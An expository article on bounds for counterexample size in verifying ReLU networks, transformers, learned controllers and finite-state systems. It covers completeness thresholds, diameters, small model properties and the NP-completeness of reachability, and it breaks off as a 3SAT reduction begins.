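# Bounds on counterexample size in the verification of neural networks and learned controllers

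## Counterexamples, their size, and what a bound would give

Neural network verification is the task of either proving that a trained network has a stated property on every allowed input or finding a counterexample, which is an input on which the property fails. Testing can find counterexamples, but a network usually has far more inputs than anyone can try, so it can pass many tests and still have one. A bound on counterexample size is a number, computed from the network and the property, such that if any counterexample exists, then one no larger than that number exists too. With such a bound, checking every allowed input up to that size and finding no failure would prove the property.

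### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Both neurons apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The first neuron computes ReLU(x), the second ReLU(x − 1), and the output is

N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

The property to verify is that for every x in [0, 2], the output stays below 0.5.

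A tester who tries x = 0, 0.25, 1.75 and 2 gets outputs of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and none of these tests fails. Looking inside the network is quicker than testing more points. Between 0 and 1 the second neuron is off, so N(x) = x. Between 1 and 2 both neurons are on, so N(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The output therefore rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2, which makes x = 1 a counterexample, along with every other point from 0.5 to 1.5.

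If the two output weights are reduced from 1 and −2 to 0.4 and −0.8, the peak drops to 0.4 and the property holds. The proof uses the same two cases. The output is 0.4x on the first half of the interval and 0.8 − 0.4x on the second, and neither exceeds 0.4. This proof had to cover the whole interval, while the refutation needed only one point.

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) define the general verification problem as deciding whether, for a network N and a condition P on its inputs and outputs, there are an x and a y such that N(x) = y and P(x, y) holds. To verify a safety property, one chooses P to describe a violation, which in the example is "0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 0.5". Any satisfying x and y then give a counterexample, and the property holds if the query is unsatisfiable. A verification algorithm is sound if its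 answers are always right and complete if it always stops with an answer. A problem is decidable if some algorithm for it is both sound and complete, however long it takes.

A witness is a proof that a counterexample exists, in a form that a checker can test quickly. The input x = 1 is a witness for the first network. So is the activation pattern "first neuron on, second neuron off". Under that pattern the network computes the function x, so the checker only has to decide whether some x satisfies both 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.5. With more inputs and neurons, this becomes a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use activation patterns as witnesses, so they never have to guess the input itself.

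The difference between refuting and proving also shapes the rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) places the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, which must supply an input for the organisers to run through the network. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

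### What "size" counts

A feedforward network like the one above has a fixed number of inputs, so the size of a counterexample is the number of bits needed to write down their values. The counterexample x = 1 takes one bit. The square root of 2 is also a counterexample, since N(√2) is about 0.59, but it cannot be written exactly in finitely many bits. This matters for proofs such as an earlier argument by Katz and colleagues about the difficulty of ReLU verification, which started by guessing a violating input and checking it. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that an algorithm cannot guess a real number unless its length is bounded. They then showed that if a violating input exists, one exists whose length is polynomial in the size of the network and the property.

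A sequence model takes inputs of any length, so the size of a counterexample is the number of symbols in it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a transformer encoder, a network that reads a whole sequence and accepts or rejects it. The encoder should accept an input only if every key from a certain list has a permitted value right after it. A counterexample is an accepted input in which at least one of these keys does not.

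A graph neural network takes a graph of nodes and edges as input, so a counterexample is a graph and its size is the number of nodes. For a learned controller, a counterexample is a run of the closed loop, in which the controller acts on a physical system and each step's output feeds into the next step's input. Its size is the number of steps up to the first failure. If a braking controller first allows a collision at step 40, the counterexample has 40 steps. These measures can combine. A run also has a starting state, and if that state consists of real numbers, the number of bits used to write them needs a separate bound.

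A robustness property requires a classifier to keep its answer when an input changes by no more than some radius ε. This radius is part of the property and determines which inputs count as violations, so it is not a bound on counterexample size. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes ε into the formula that expresses the property, and each VNN-COMP instance also fixes ε in advance. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 produces a stronger property, which a proof for 0.1 does not settle. A size bound restricts only the search, and it comes with a guarantee that if a counterexample exists, there is one within the bound.

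In machine learning, a "model" is a trained network, but in logic, a model of a formula is a structure that makes the formula true, such as an assignment of numbers to its variables or a database. The "small model property" of a logic therefore concerns small satisfying structures, not small networks. When the formula describes a violation, its models are the counterexamples.

### Four premises

The step from a bound to a usable verification method rests on four premises.

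1. A bound exists: there is a number B such that, if the property fails at all, it fails on some counterexample of size at most B.
2. An algorithm can compute B from the system and the property.
3. An algorithm can check any single candidate, deciding whether it breaks the property.
4. The candidates of size up to B are few enough to search.

The first three make verification decidable. An algorithm can compute B, check every candidate up to that size in turn, and answer "violated" at the first failure or "proved" if none fails. The list of candidates is finite as long as size counts the symbols of a finite description. This doesn't limit the running time, though. A problem is tractable when some algorithm's running time grows slowly enough, usually polynomially, for the algorithm to be usable on real systems. Whether exhaustive search meets that standard depends entirely on the number of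 candidates.

It is usually easy to prove that a bound on counterexample size exists. There are finitely many systems of size up to n, and each one that has a counterexample has a smallest one. The size of the largest of these smallest counterexamples is a bound for n, but this argument gives no way to compute it. *The Decision Problem for Regular First-Order Theories* (2024), a paper on logic, distinguishes a weak and a strong bounded model property. A class of formulas has the weak property if some function bounds the size of the smallest model, and the strong property if that function is computable. With real-valued inputs, even the weak property can fail. If the only forbidden inputs in [0, 2] were those with x² = 2, the only counterexample would be √2, which cannot be written exactly in binary with any finite number of bits.

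Checking a candidate counterexample means running the system on it and evaluating the property. For a ReLU network with rational weights, this can be done with exact arithmetic on fractions. If the activation functions use the exponential, the outputs are generally irrational, and comparing them with a threshold is no longer routine.

Even a small bound on counterexample length can leave too many candidates to check one by one. There are about two million binary words of up to 20 letters, but about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of up to 100 letters, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need some 80 trillion years. A search can still be fast if it doesn't have to check every candidate. For example, a deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*,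 show that inputs of up to 2c − 2 letters are enough to tell apart any two such automata with at most c states. For 51 states, that is 100 letters. Instead of trying every word, the textbook method runs both automata side by side and tracks only which pair of states they are in. There are 51 × 51 = 2,601 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

*On the automated verification of web applications with embedded SQL* (2016) applies the whole argument to programs that query and update database tables. The method reduces the question of whether a program can break its contract to whether any finite structure satisfies a formula with two variables. Mortimer had proved that if such a formula has a model, it has one of size at most doubly exponential in the formula's length, and Grädel, Kolaitis and Vardi later reduced this bound to a single exponential. The basic algorithm computes the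 bound, guesses a structure no larger than that, and evaluates the formula on it. Verification is therefore decidable, but the structures can be exponentially large. The paper's own procedure passes the search to a SAT solver, a program that looks for satisfying assignments to Boolean formulas.

### From decidability back to a bound

Conversely, suppose an algorithm D decides verification for some class of systems. Suppose also that there are only finitely many systems and properties of each size, that an algorithm can list them, and that an algorithm can list and check candidate counterexamples, each of finite size. Then the following procedure computes a bound for size n.

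1. List every pair of a system and a property whose combined size is at most n.
2. Run D on each pair.
3. Wherever D reports a violation, go through the candidates in order of size until a counterexample turns up, and note its size.
4. Return the largest size noted, or zero if there is none.

The search in the third step always ends, because D has already shown that a counterexample exists. Without D, the search would run forever on any system that satisfies its property, and we could not tell by waiting whether a search would run forever or was about to succeed. The number returned is the best possible bound for size n, since at least one system on the list has no smaller counterexample.

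Chen and colleagues prove this for programs that classify words. They ask how long training examples must be before a learner that fits all of them is right at every length. In their setting, the property is that two programs agree on every word, and a counterexample is a word on which they differ. They show that a computable bound on the length of that word exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two programs agree on every word. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, rely on the same equivalence, under the condition that an algorithm can tell whether a given program accepts a given word.

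It follows that where verification is undecidable, no computable bound exists. Context-free grammars, the rule systems that describe nested structures such as balanced brackets, are a standard example. No algorithm decides whether two of them generate the same words, so Chen and colleagues conclude that no computable function of the grammars' size bounds the length of the shortest word on which they differ. Such a word exists whenever two grammars generate different sets of words. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is some n for which two such grammars of size at most n agree on every word of up to f(n) letters.

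In logic, one can sometimes compute a bound without starting from a decision procedure. Zielenkiewicz (2021), in *Small model property reflects in games and automata*, considers classes of formulas in which every satisfiable formula has a finite model and an algorithm can recognise the models that belong to the class. The procedure searches in parallel through finite structures for a model of the formula and through proofs for a refutation. One of the searches must succeed. If the procedure finds a model, it returns the model's size. If it finds a refutation, it returns 1, since any number is a valid bound for a formula with no model.

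A bound computed from a decision procedure has no practical use, because calculating it requires first solving every verification problem of that size. The bounds that save work come from the system's layers, its weights, or the number format it computes in.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts decidable problems by the time or memory they need in the worst case, measured against the length of the input.

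- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains those where every "yes" has a witness of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Whether a ReLU network can violate a linear property is one of them, and among the hardest.
- coNP is the mirror image, with short witnesses for "no". If "is there a counterexample?" is in NP, then "does the property hold?" is in coNP.
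- PSPACE contains the problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take. A search through 2ⁿ states can fit here if it remembers only a few states at a time.
- NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the witness and the time to check it may be exponential. Satisfiability of the two-variable formulas above belongs here.
- EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. Yang and colleagues cite an example: deciding whether a transformer accepts any word at all, when each attention head picks out a single position.
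- Undecidable problems have no algorithm that is right on every instance, with any amount of time or memory.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside NEXPTIME, which lies inside EXPSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

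If checking a candidate counterexample takes polynomial time, a polynomial bound on counterexample size puts the problem of deciding whether one exists in NP, and an exponential bound puts it in NEXPTIME. These classes are upper limits on the problem's complexity, and a better method may improve on them, as it does for finite automata.

### Unary and binary limits

Some verification problems include a limit T in their input, for example "does the property fail on any word of at most T symbols?" The encoding of T affects the complexity class. A limit of one million adds a million symbols to the input in unary but only 20 digits in binary.

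Sälzer and colleagues study how a length limit T affects the difficulty of deciding whether a transformer encoder accepts any word. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess a word of at most T symbols and run the encoder on it in time polynomial in T and the size of the encoder. If T is written in unary, this is polynomial in the length of the input, so the problem is in NP. If T is written in binary, it can be exponential in the number of digits, so the algorithm only shows that the problem is in NEXPTIME. For a sufficiently expressive class of encoders, the problem is complete for NP in the first case and for NEXPTIME in the second. The proof uses tiling puzzles. These encoders can check whether a word describes a legal arrangement of tiles, so a method for finding accepted words would also solve the puzzles. The same construction shows that the problem is undecidable without a length limit.

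The search for a given T takes equally long in either notation. The notation changes only the input length against which that time is measured, and binary length is more informative when the limit comes from a short formula such as 2ⁿ.

A limit that a user picks, such as the context window of a deployed language model, is part of the property, just as the radius ε is. It makes verification decidable for any encoder whose output is computable, because there are then finitely many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, the number of inputs has more than 19,000 digits.

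## Completeness thresholds and small models in finite-state systems

Engineers who verify digital circuits have worked with bounds on counterexample length since the late 1990s. A circuit with n one-bit memory cells has at most 2ⁿ states, and each tick of its clock moves it from one state to the next. As with learned controllers, a counterexample is a run, and its length is the number of steps. Because the circuit has finitely many states, an algorithm can always compute a bound on this length, though the size of the bound varies from circuit to circuit.

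### Searching runs of at most k steps

Model checking means deciding whether every run of a system satisfies a property. Bounded model checking restricts the search to runs of at most k steps. A tool writes the search as a single Boolean formula, whose variables are the bits of the states s₀, …, sₖ along a run. If the property is that p holds in every state, the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ)).

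Here I(s₀) means that s₀ is a starting state, T(s, s′) means that the system can move from s to s′ in one step, and the last bracket means that p fails somewhere along the run. If a SAT solver finds a satisfying assignment, the assignment gives each state of a counterexample. If no satisfying assignment exists, the tool increases k and tries again.

A counterexample to a property such as "every request eventually gets an answer" must be an infinite run, because after any finite number of steps the answer might still come. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (Biere, Heljanko and colleagues, 2006) explains that a finite search is still enough. If a finite-state system has a violating run, it has one that follows a finite path and then repeats a loop forever, called a lasso. The tool adds the constraint that the last state equals an earlier one, and the counterexample's length is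 the number of steps until the loop closes.

Finding no violation within k steps does not rule out a violation at step k + 1. In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2004) list three ways the search can end: the tool finds a violation, the formula becomes too hard for the solver, or k reaches a completeness threshold. They define a completeness threshold for a system and a property as any number CT such that, if no run of length CT or less violates the property, no run does.

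The smallest threshold is 0 if the property holds, because no run violates it. If the property fails, the smallest threshold is the length of the shortest counterexample, since any shorter search finds nothing. A positive value therefore means that the property fails, while 0 means that it either holds or fails in a starting state, which a search with k = 0 can check. Finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as verification, because anyone who knew it could settle the property almost at once.

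Clarke and colleagues instead look for a larger threshold that takes less information to compute. They ignore which states satisfy p and measure only the graph of states and steps. Their threshold is the maximum length of a shortest counterexample across all systems with the same measurements.

### Diameter and recurrence diameter

The diameter d of a system is the largest distance between two reachable states, where distance is the number of steps on a shortest path. The recurrence diameter rd is the length of the longest path that visits no state twice. Clarke and colleagues write d_I and rd_I for the versions that count only paths from a starting state. A shortest path never visits a state twice, so the diameter is at most the recurrence diameter.

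The diameter d_I is a completeness threshold for invariants, which are properties of the form "p holds in every reachable state". If a state that violates p is reachable, some run reaches it in at most d_I steps, so searching to depth d_I without finding one proves the invariant.

The recurrence diameter is used for properties of the form "p eventually holds". A counterexample must avoid p forever, and the short paths between states may all pass through states where p holds. Take a ring of 1,000 states, each leading to the next, and add a hub with steps to and from every state on the ring. Any state can reach any other through the hub, so the diameter is 2. Suppose the system starts on the ring and the property is that it eventually visits the hub. The only run that violates this property goes round the ring forever, first returning to its starting state after 1,000 steps. A search to depth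 2 misses this run, but a search to depth 1,000, the recurrence diameter, finds it.

An n-bit counter shows how long even the shortest paths can be. The counter starts at zero, adds one at every step, and returns to zero after reaching 2ⁿ − 1. Let the only bad state be the one in which every bit is 1. With three bits, the run goes 000, 001, 010 and so on, and reaches 111 after seven steps. The n-bit counter has only one run, which first reaches the bad state at step 2ⁿ − 1. Both d_I and rd_I have this value, and so does the smallest completeness threshold. With 32 bits, the circuit needs only a few gates per bit, but the bad state is 4,294,967,295 steps away, so a search of the first four billion steps would miss it. No n-bit system can have a longer loop-free path, because it has only 2ⁿ states.

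The gap between the diameter and the recurrence diameter is largest in a fully connected graph. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (Abdulaziz and Berger, 2021) describes a system with two Boolean variables and four actions, each of which sets the variables to a different combination of values. Every state is one action away from every other, so the diameter is 1. The path 00, 11, 01, 10 visits every state without repeating one, so the recurrence diameter is 3. With n variables, the diameter is still 1, but the longest loop-free path visits all 2ⁿ states, so the recurrence diameter is 2ⁿ − 1. For 20 variables, a search to depth 1 is enough to prove an invariant, while a search bounded by the recurrence diameter would go to depth 1,048,575.

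### A threshold for every temporal property

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of infinite runs, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For properties this general, the system's graph alone isn't enough to bound the length of the shortest counterexample. Suppose a system alternates between two states, idle and alarm, and the property is that the alarm never sounds twice. The shortest violation is idle, alarm, idle, alarm, which takes three steps and visits each state twice. Cutting out the repetition leaves only one alarm, which doesn't violate the property.

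The remedy is to record what has happened so far. For every LTL property, one can build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate it. The automaton has finitely many states, some marked as accepting, and it accepts an infinite run if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often while reading that run. Clarke and colleagues combine the system and the automaton into a product Ψ, whose states each pair a system state with an automaton state. In the alarm example, "idle, no alarm yet" and "idle, one alarm so far" are different states of Ψ. The property fails exactly when Ψ has a run that reaches a loop containing an accepting state.

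They prove that the following number is a completeness threshold for any LTL property:

min(rd_I(Ψ) + 1, d_I(Ψ) + d(Ψ)).

If an accepting state lies on a reachable loop, a shortest path from the start to that state has at most d_I(Ψ) steps, and a shortest path from the state back to itself has at most d(Ψ). Together they form a lasso of at most d_I(Ψ) + d(Ψ) steps. This argument works only if d(Ψ) also covers paths from a state back to itself. If it covers only distances between different states, the sum can be one too small. For example, if the start leads to a and b, a and b lead to each other, and a is accepting, then d_I(Ψ) and d(Ψ) are both 1, but the shortest lasso (start, a, b, a) has three steps.

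To see why rd_I(Ψ) + 1 steps are enough, suppose a shortest lasso has more. Without the step that closes the loop, which accounts for the added 1, the path is still longer than any loop-free path, so it visits some state twice. If an accepting state lies between the two visits, the run has already completed a suitable loop at the second visit and can stop there. Otherwise, we can cut out the stretch between the visits and join the ends, and the remaining run still reaches the accepting state and returns to it. Both cases give a shorter lasso, which is a contradiction.

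Either d_I + d or rd_I + 1 can be the smaller number. If Ψ is a fully connected graph with a self-loop on every state, d_I + d is 2 and rd_I + 1 is the number of states. If d_I, d and rd_I are all 3, d_I + d is 6 and rd_I + 1 is 4.

### The cost of searching that far

A formula for a k-step run contains a copy of every state bit for each of the run's k + 1 states. For a ten-bit system with a threshold of 1,023, that makes 10,240 variables. In the worst case a SAT solver takes time exponential in the number of variables, and 10,240 variables have 2¹⁰²⁴⁰ possible assignments. A graph search that marks each state it reaches would explore at most 1,024 states. In general the threshold can be exponential in the number of state bits, and the solving time can be exponential in the threshold. Clarke and colleagues conclude that bounded model checking is doubly exponential, while standard LTL model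 checking is singly exponential.

Clarke and colleagues attribute the gap to memory. A SAT-based search keeps no list of visited states, so it may explore the same state again along every path that leads there. Their example is a chain of diamonds, in which the run repeatedly splits in two and rejoins. Thirty diamonds have 91 states but more than a billion paths from one end to the other. They also tried a singly exponential version that blocks states the solver has already visited. It was slower in their experiments because it forces the solver to assign variables in a fixed order, so the solver loses its main strength, which is choosing where to search next.

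The threshold is also hard to compute. If the graph is given as an explicit list of states and steps, an algorithm can find the diameter in polynomial time, but finding the recurrence diameter is NP-hard. For systems described compactly by their variables, Abdulaziz and Berger note that the same problem is NEXPTIME-hard. In *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (2005), Clarke, Kroening and colleagues speed up the standard test for loop-free paths by sorting the states and comparing only neighbours instead of every pair. On an artificial benchmark, their method was faster for recurrence diameters above about 60. They found no industrial circuit that was deep enough for the method to help but still shallow enough for bounded model checking.

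Real circuits are often far from the worst case. Clarke and colleagues report that about 25% of the hardware components examined in an earlier study had a diameter below 20, and they name counters as the main cause of exponentially long loop-free paths. A shallow bug takes little computation to find, however large the threshold is. A proof can also require less work than searching to the threshold. Kenneth McMillan developed methods that check during the search whether it can stop, and in every example he tried, the search stopped before the threshold.

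Abdulaziz and Berger reduce the computation needed by splitting a system into parts, each of which keeps only some of the variables. The recurrence diameters of the parts bound the diameter of the whole system, but their diameters do not. This is a reason to compute recurrence diameters even for problems where the diameter would be the better threshold. They apply the method to automated planning, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their bounds were in many cases orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods, and they helped a SAT-based planner solve more problems.

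### Small models and cutoffs

The models of an LTL formula are runs, and LTL has the small model property, which means that every satisfiable formula is true of some lasso whose length is at most exponential in the length of the formula. The proof works by shortening a path in the formula's Büchi automaton, which has at most exponentially many states. Some formulas do need exponentially long lassos. For example, a formula of length polynomial in n can specify that n bits start at zero and count upwards forever, and the shortest lasso that satisfies it has 2ⁿ steps.

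A small model bound depends only on the formula, while a completeness threshold also depends on the system. The formula "at some point every bit is 1" is true of a run that starts with all bits set to 1. The n-bit counter has no such run, since it needs 2ⁿ − 1 steps to reach that state. A small model of the violation therefore need not be a counterexample for the system. The method for web applications described earlier could use a small model bound directly because its formula described both the program and the violation.

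*Constraint LTL Satisfiability Checking without Automata* (2012) presents a method for deciding satisfiability in an extension of LTL that can compare numbers at different points of a run. The method searches for lassos of increasing length and uses the recurrence diameter of the formula's automaton as the completeness threshold. This works only if every lasso of symbolic comparisons corresponds to an actual sequence of numbers. Over the natural numbers, for example, a loop of comparisons can satisfy "x is always larger than its next value", but no actual sequence can, because natural numbers cannot decrease forever.

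Many protocols run the same program on n computers. For such a protocol, a cutoff is a number c such that correctness with c processes implies correctness with any number. A cutoff doesn't limit the length of runs, so the verifier still needs a completeness threshold or some other complete method for the system with c processes. Conversely, checking a system of three processes up to its completeness threshold doesn't show that the protocol is correct with four. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2020) lists cutoff results for consensus algorithms, in which processes agree on a value, and for failure detectors, which report crashed processes. For the failure detectors, researchers proved a cutoff and then ran model checkers on the system of that size. Without such a proof, researchers who check only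 small instances rely on the small-scope hypothesis, the assumption that most bugs show up in small cases. Verification for every number of processes is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can compute a cutoff for every protocol and property.

More recent work applies the term "completeness threshold" to the sizes of a program's inputs. In his thesis *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, Reinhard (2024) studies how to prove that programs that go through arrays without allocating or freeing memory never access invalid memory. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) works through a program with two size inputs, s and n. Constraints derived from the program's code limit the values of s at which an error could appear. With the constants in the example, checking s = 2 covers every s. The time saved can be used to check larger values of n, such as all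 those up to 15, but the proof covers only the values of n checked.

### Fault-tolerant algorithms with diameters of 1 to 8

Distributed algorithms provide unusually favourable evidence about the size of completeness thresholds. A fault-tolerant algorithm has to work for any number n of processes and any permitted number of faults. Each choice of these numbers gives a finite system, but there are infinitely many choices. If the diameter grew with n, no single threshold would cover all of these systems.

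FloodMin is a synchronous consensus algorithm, so all processes move in lockstep rounds. Each of the n processes starts with 0 or 1. In every round it sends its value to all the others and adopts the smallest value it has received. A process that crashes while sending may reach only some of the others. Suppose one process starts with 0 and is about to crash, and all the others start with 1. In a slow run, it passes the 0 to a single process, which crashes in the next round after passing it to another single process, and so on. With f crashes, the survivors all hold 0 only after f + 1 rounds. In a fast run, the first process passes the 0 to f − 1 others in the first round. These all crash in the second round, but by the end of that round every survivor has received the 0. Both runs end with f crashed processes and n − f survivors holding 0, but with 100 crashes the slow run takes 101 rounds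 and the fast run takes two.

*Verifying safety of synchronous fault-tolerant algorithms by bounded model checking* (Stoilkovska, Konnov and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure that tests whether such shortcuts exist for every run. The procedure tries one candidate diameter after another. For each candidate, an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic, checks whether every run can be replaced by a run of at most that length with the same start and end, for all numbers of processes and faults. The diameters found were between 1 and 8. According to the survey by Konnov and colleagues, the procedure found a diameter for 14 of 16 algorithms, and bounded model checking then verified the safety of all 14.

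The measurements are of published algorithms, so they don't guarantee that a new algorithm will have a bounded diameter. The general problem is undecidable, and some algorithms that fit the same formal description have unbounded diameter. For three of the 16 algorithms, a theorem also explains why the diameter is bounded.

In an asynchronous algorithm, processes take their steps one at a time and in any order, which makes runs much longer. Konnov, Lazić and colleagues (2016), in *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification*, shorten these runs by reordering steps that do not affect one another and merging identical steps of many processes into one. In the survey's example, a run of seven merged steps becomes a run of four that reaches the same configuration. They prove that if one of these algorithms violates its specification, it has a counterexample whose length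 does not depend on the number of processes. They used this result to verify ten algorithms, both for safety properties and for properties that something eventually happens, whereas earlier methods had verified two. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Lazić (2020), in *Complexity of Verification and Synthesis of Threshold Automata*, showed that the verification problem for this class is NP-complete.

The survey also describes an earlier technique that computed diameters for asynchronous algorithms and ran ordinary bounded model checking up to them, but it could not finish because the bounds were too high. Better encodings made a large difference. For Tendermint, the consensus algorithm of the Cosmos blockchain network, a standard model checker could handle up to 20 processes in reasonable time, while the network had 125. The researchers' own tool took two seconds to prove, for any number of processes,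 that no two correct processes decide differently in the same round. The proof covers only a single round, because Tendermint lets processes use messages from earlier rounds and the available method for combining rounds does not allow that.

### Finitely many states and loops to cut

The graph-based thresholds rely on the fact that a run with more steps than the system has states must visit some state twice. Since what can happen next depends only on the current state, we can cut out everything between the two visits and still have a run of the system. The results for distributed algorithms hold across infinitely many systems because their proofs shorten runs in other ways, by merging and reordering steps.

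If the state includes a real number, such as a temperature or a position, a run may never return to exactly the same state. The run then has no loop to cut, and the recurrence diameter can be infinite, as it is for many learned controllers. Storing the state in machine numbers makes the diameter finite. However, six 32-bit numbers allow 2¹⁹² states, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, so counting states gives a valid threshold that is too large for any search to reach.

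## ReLU networks: counterexamples are short but hard to find

Every input to a feedforward network passes through the same fixed number of layers, so only the number of bits in the input needs a bound. For ReLU networks and linear properties, this bound is polynomial, but deciding whether a counterexample exists is still NP-complete.

### The reachability problem

The reachability problem is the general verification problem restricted to linear properties. An instance consists of a network N with rational weights and biases, a condition φ_in on the inputs and a condition φ_out on the outputs. Each condition is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, such as x₁ ≤ 1 or y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0. The problem is to decide whether some real vector x satisfies φ_in and has an output N(x) that satisfies φ_out. When φ_out describes a violation, such an x is a counterexample.

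A list of inequalities that must all hold cannot express "or". So to check that a digit classifier keeps its answer "3", a verifier runs nine separate queries, one for each other digit that might score higher than 3.

The following network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − 1). Its output is

N(x₁, x₂) = h₁ − h₂.

The property is that the output stays below 1/3, so φ_out is y ≥ 1/3. The property fails only at the point (1/3, 0), which random tests would almost certainly miss. The number 1/3 has no finite binary expansion, but it is short as a fraction. In this section, the size of a number is the total number of bits in its numerator and denominator.

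### Two choices of witness

In 2017, Katz and colleagues argued that reachability is NP-complete. To show that it is in NP, they guess a violating input and check it, but they don't bound the input's length. If the shortest violating input had exponentially many bits, writing it down would take exponential time.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out this gap. They did not doubt the result, and thought that a bound might follow from how precisely the input must be approximated, but they knew of no such argument. They avoided the question by using the activation pattern as the witness. A pattern has one bit per ReLU, so its length is polynomial in the size of the network. It remains to show that an algorithm can check a pattern in polynomial time, which takes four steps.

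1. Write the network as a system of constraints. Each ReLU contributes an equation h = ReLU(z), where z is a linear expression in the values of the previous layer. Add the inequalities of φ_in and φ_out.
2. Guess for each ReLU whether it is on or off.
3. Replace each ReLU equation with linear constraints. If the guess is "on", these are z ≥ 0 and h = z. If it is "off", they are z ≤ 0 and h = 0.
4. Solve the resulting linear program.

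Any solution of the linear program gives a violating input, because the constraints in step 3 imply h = ReLU(z) in either case. Conversely, running the network on a violating input shows which ReLUs are on, and the linear program for that pattern has a solution. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the linear program for at least one pattern has a solution. The program's size grows linearly with the network, so checking a pattern takes polynomial time.

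The example has two ReLUs, so it has four patterns and four linear programs. Each program also constrains x₁ and x₂ to lie between 0 and 1.

| h₁ | h₂ | Constraints from the pattern | Output | Can it reach 1/3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≥ 1/3 | 1 − 2x₁ − x₂ | Yes, at (1/3, 0) |
| on | off | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1/3 | x₁ − x₂ | Yes, at (1/3, 0) |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ ≥ 1/3 | 1 − 3x₁ | No, it is at most 0 |
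| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1/3 | 0 | No |

The counterexample appears twice because 3x₁ − 1 is zero there, so h₂ counts as both active and inactive. This overlap is harmless, since one feasible program is enough.

A real verifier has to find a correct guess, which an NP algorithm only has to check. The networks in ACAS Xu, a widely used test set for verifiers, advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

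### From a pattern back to a short input

In the journal version of their paper, Sälzer and Lange derived the missing bound from their own proof. A violating input is part of a solution to a linear program. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose size is polynomial in the size of the program.

The theorem holds because some solution satisfies enough of the inequalities as equalities to determine every variable, once any free variables are set to zero. Cramer's rule then gives each variable as a ratio of two determinants built from the program's coefficients. With k variables and whole-number coefficients of at most b bits, each determinant has at most about k(b + log₂ k) bits. In the example with h₁ on and h₂ off, the equalities are x₁ − x₂ = 1/3 and 3x₁ = 1, which give x₁ = 1/3 and x₂ = 0.

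A network the size of those in ACAS Xu needs 310 variables, one for each input, ReLU and output. Suppose the network violates its property, and clearing denominators leaves coefficients of at most 32 bits. Then some violating input has numerators and denominators of at most about 12,500 bits each, so its five values fit in about 125,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes.

The procedure of Katz and colleagues is therefore correct if it guesses only inputs of this length. But searching this way is worse than going through the patterns, because there are about 2¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰ candidate inputs and only 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

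The linear program can also encode whether a neuron is on or off with an added variable that can only be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange note that this encoding needs a constant larger than any value the neuron can take. In general, such a constant is guaranteed to exist only if the property limits every input. The proof by activation patterns doesn't need this constant. It also extends to other piecewise-linear activations by guessing which linear piece applies to each neuron.

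All of this requires the weights to be known constants. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, observes that the pattern argument is a special case of Sontag's 1985 theorem about formulas of real addition. These formulas can include a constant times an unknown, but not a product of two unknowns. Suppose we ask whether a memory fault could change the weights, within given ranges, so that the network violates its property. Then both the weights and the values they multiply are unknown, so linear programming no longer applies. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to solving polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, for which the ordinary reachability problem is in P.

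### Encoding 3SAT in a network

Finite automata can be searched quickly without trying every pattern, but the hardness proof shows that no search is fast for ReLU networks in general unless P = NP. The proof translates the NP-complete problem 3SAT into reachability. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a Boolean variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

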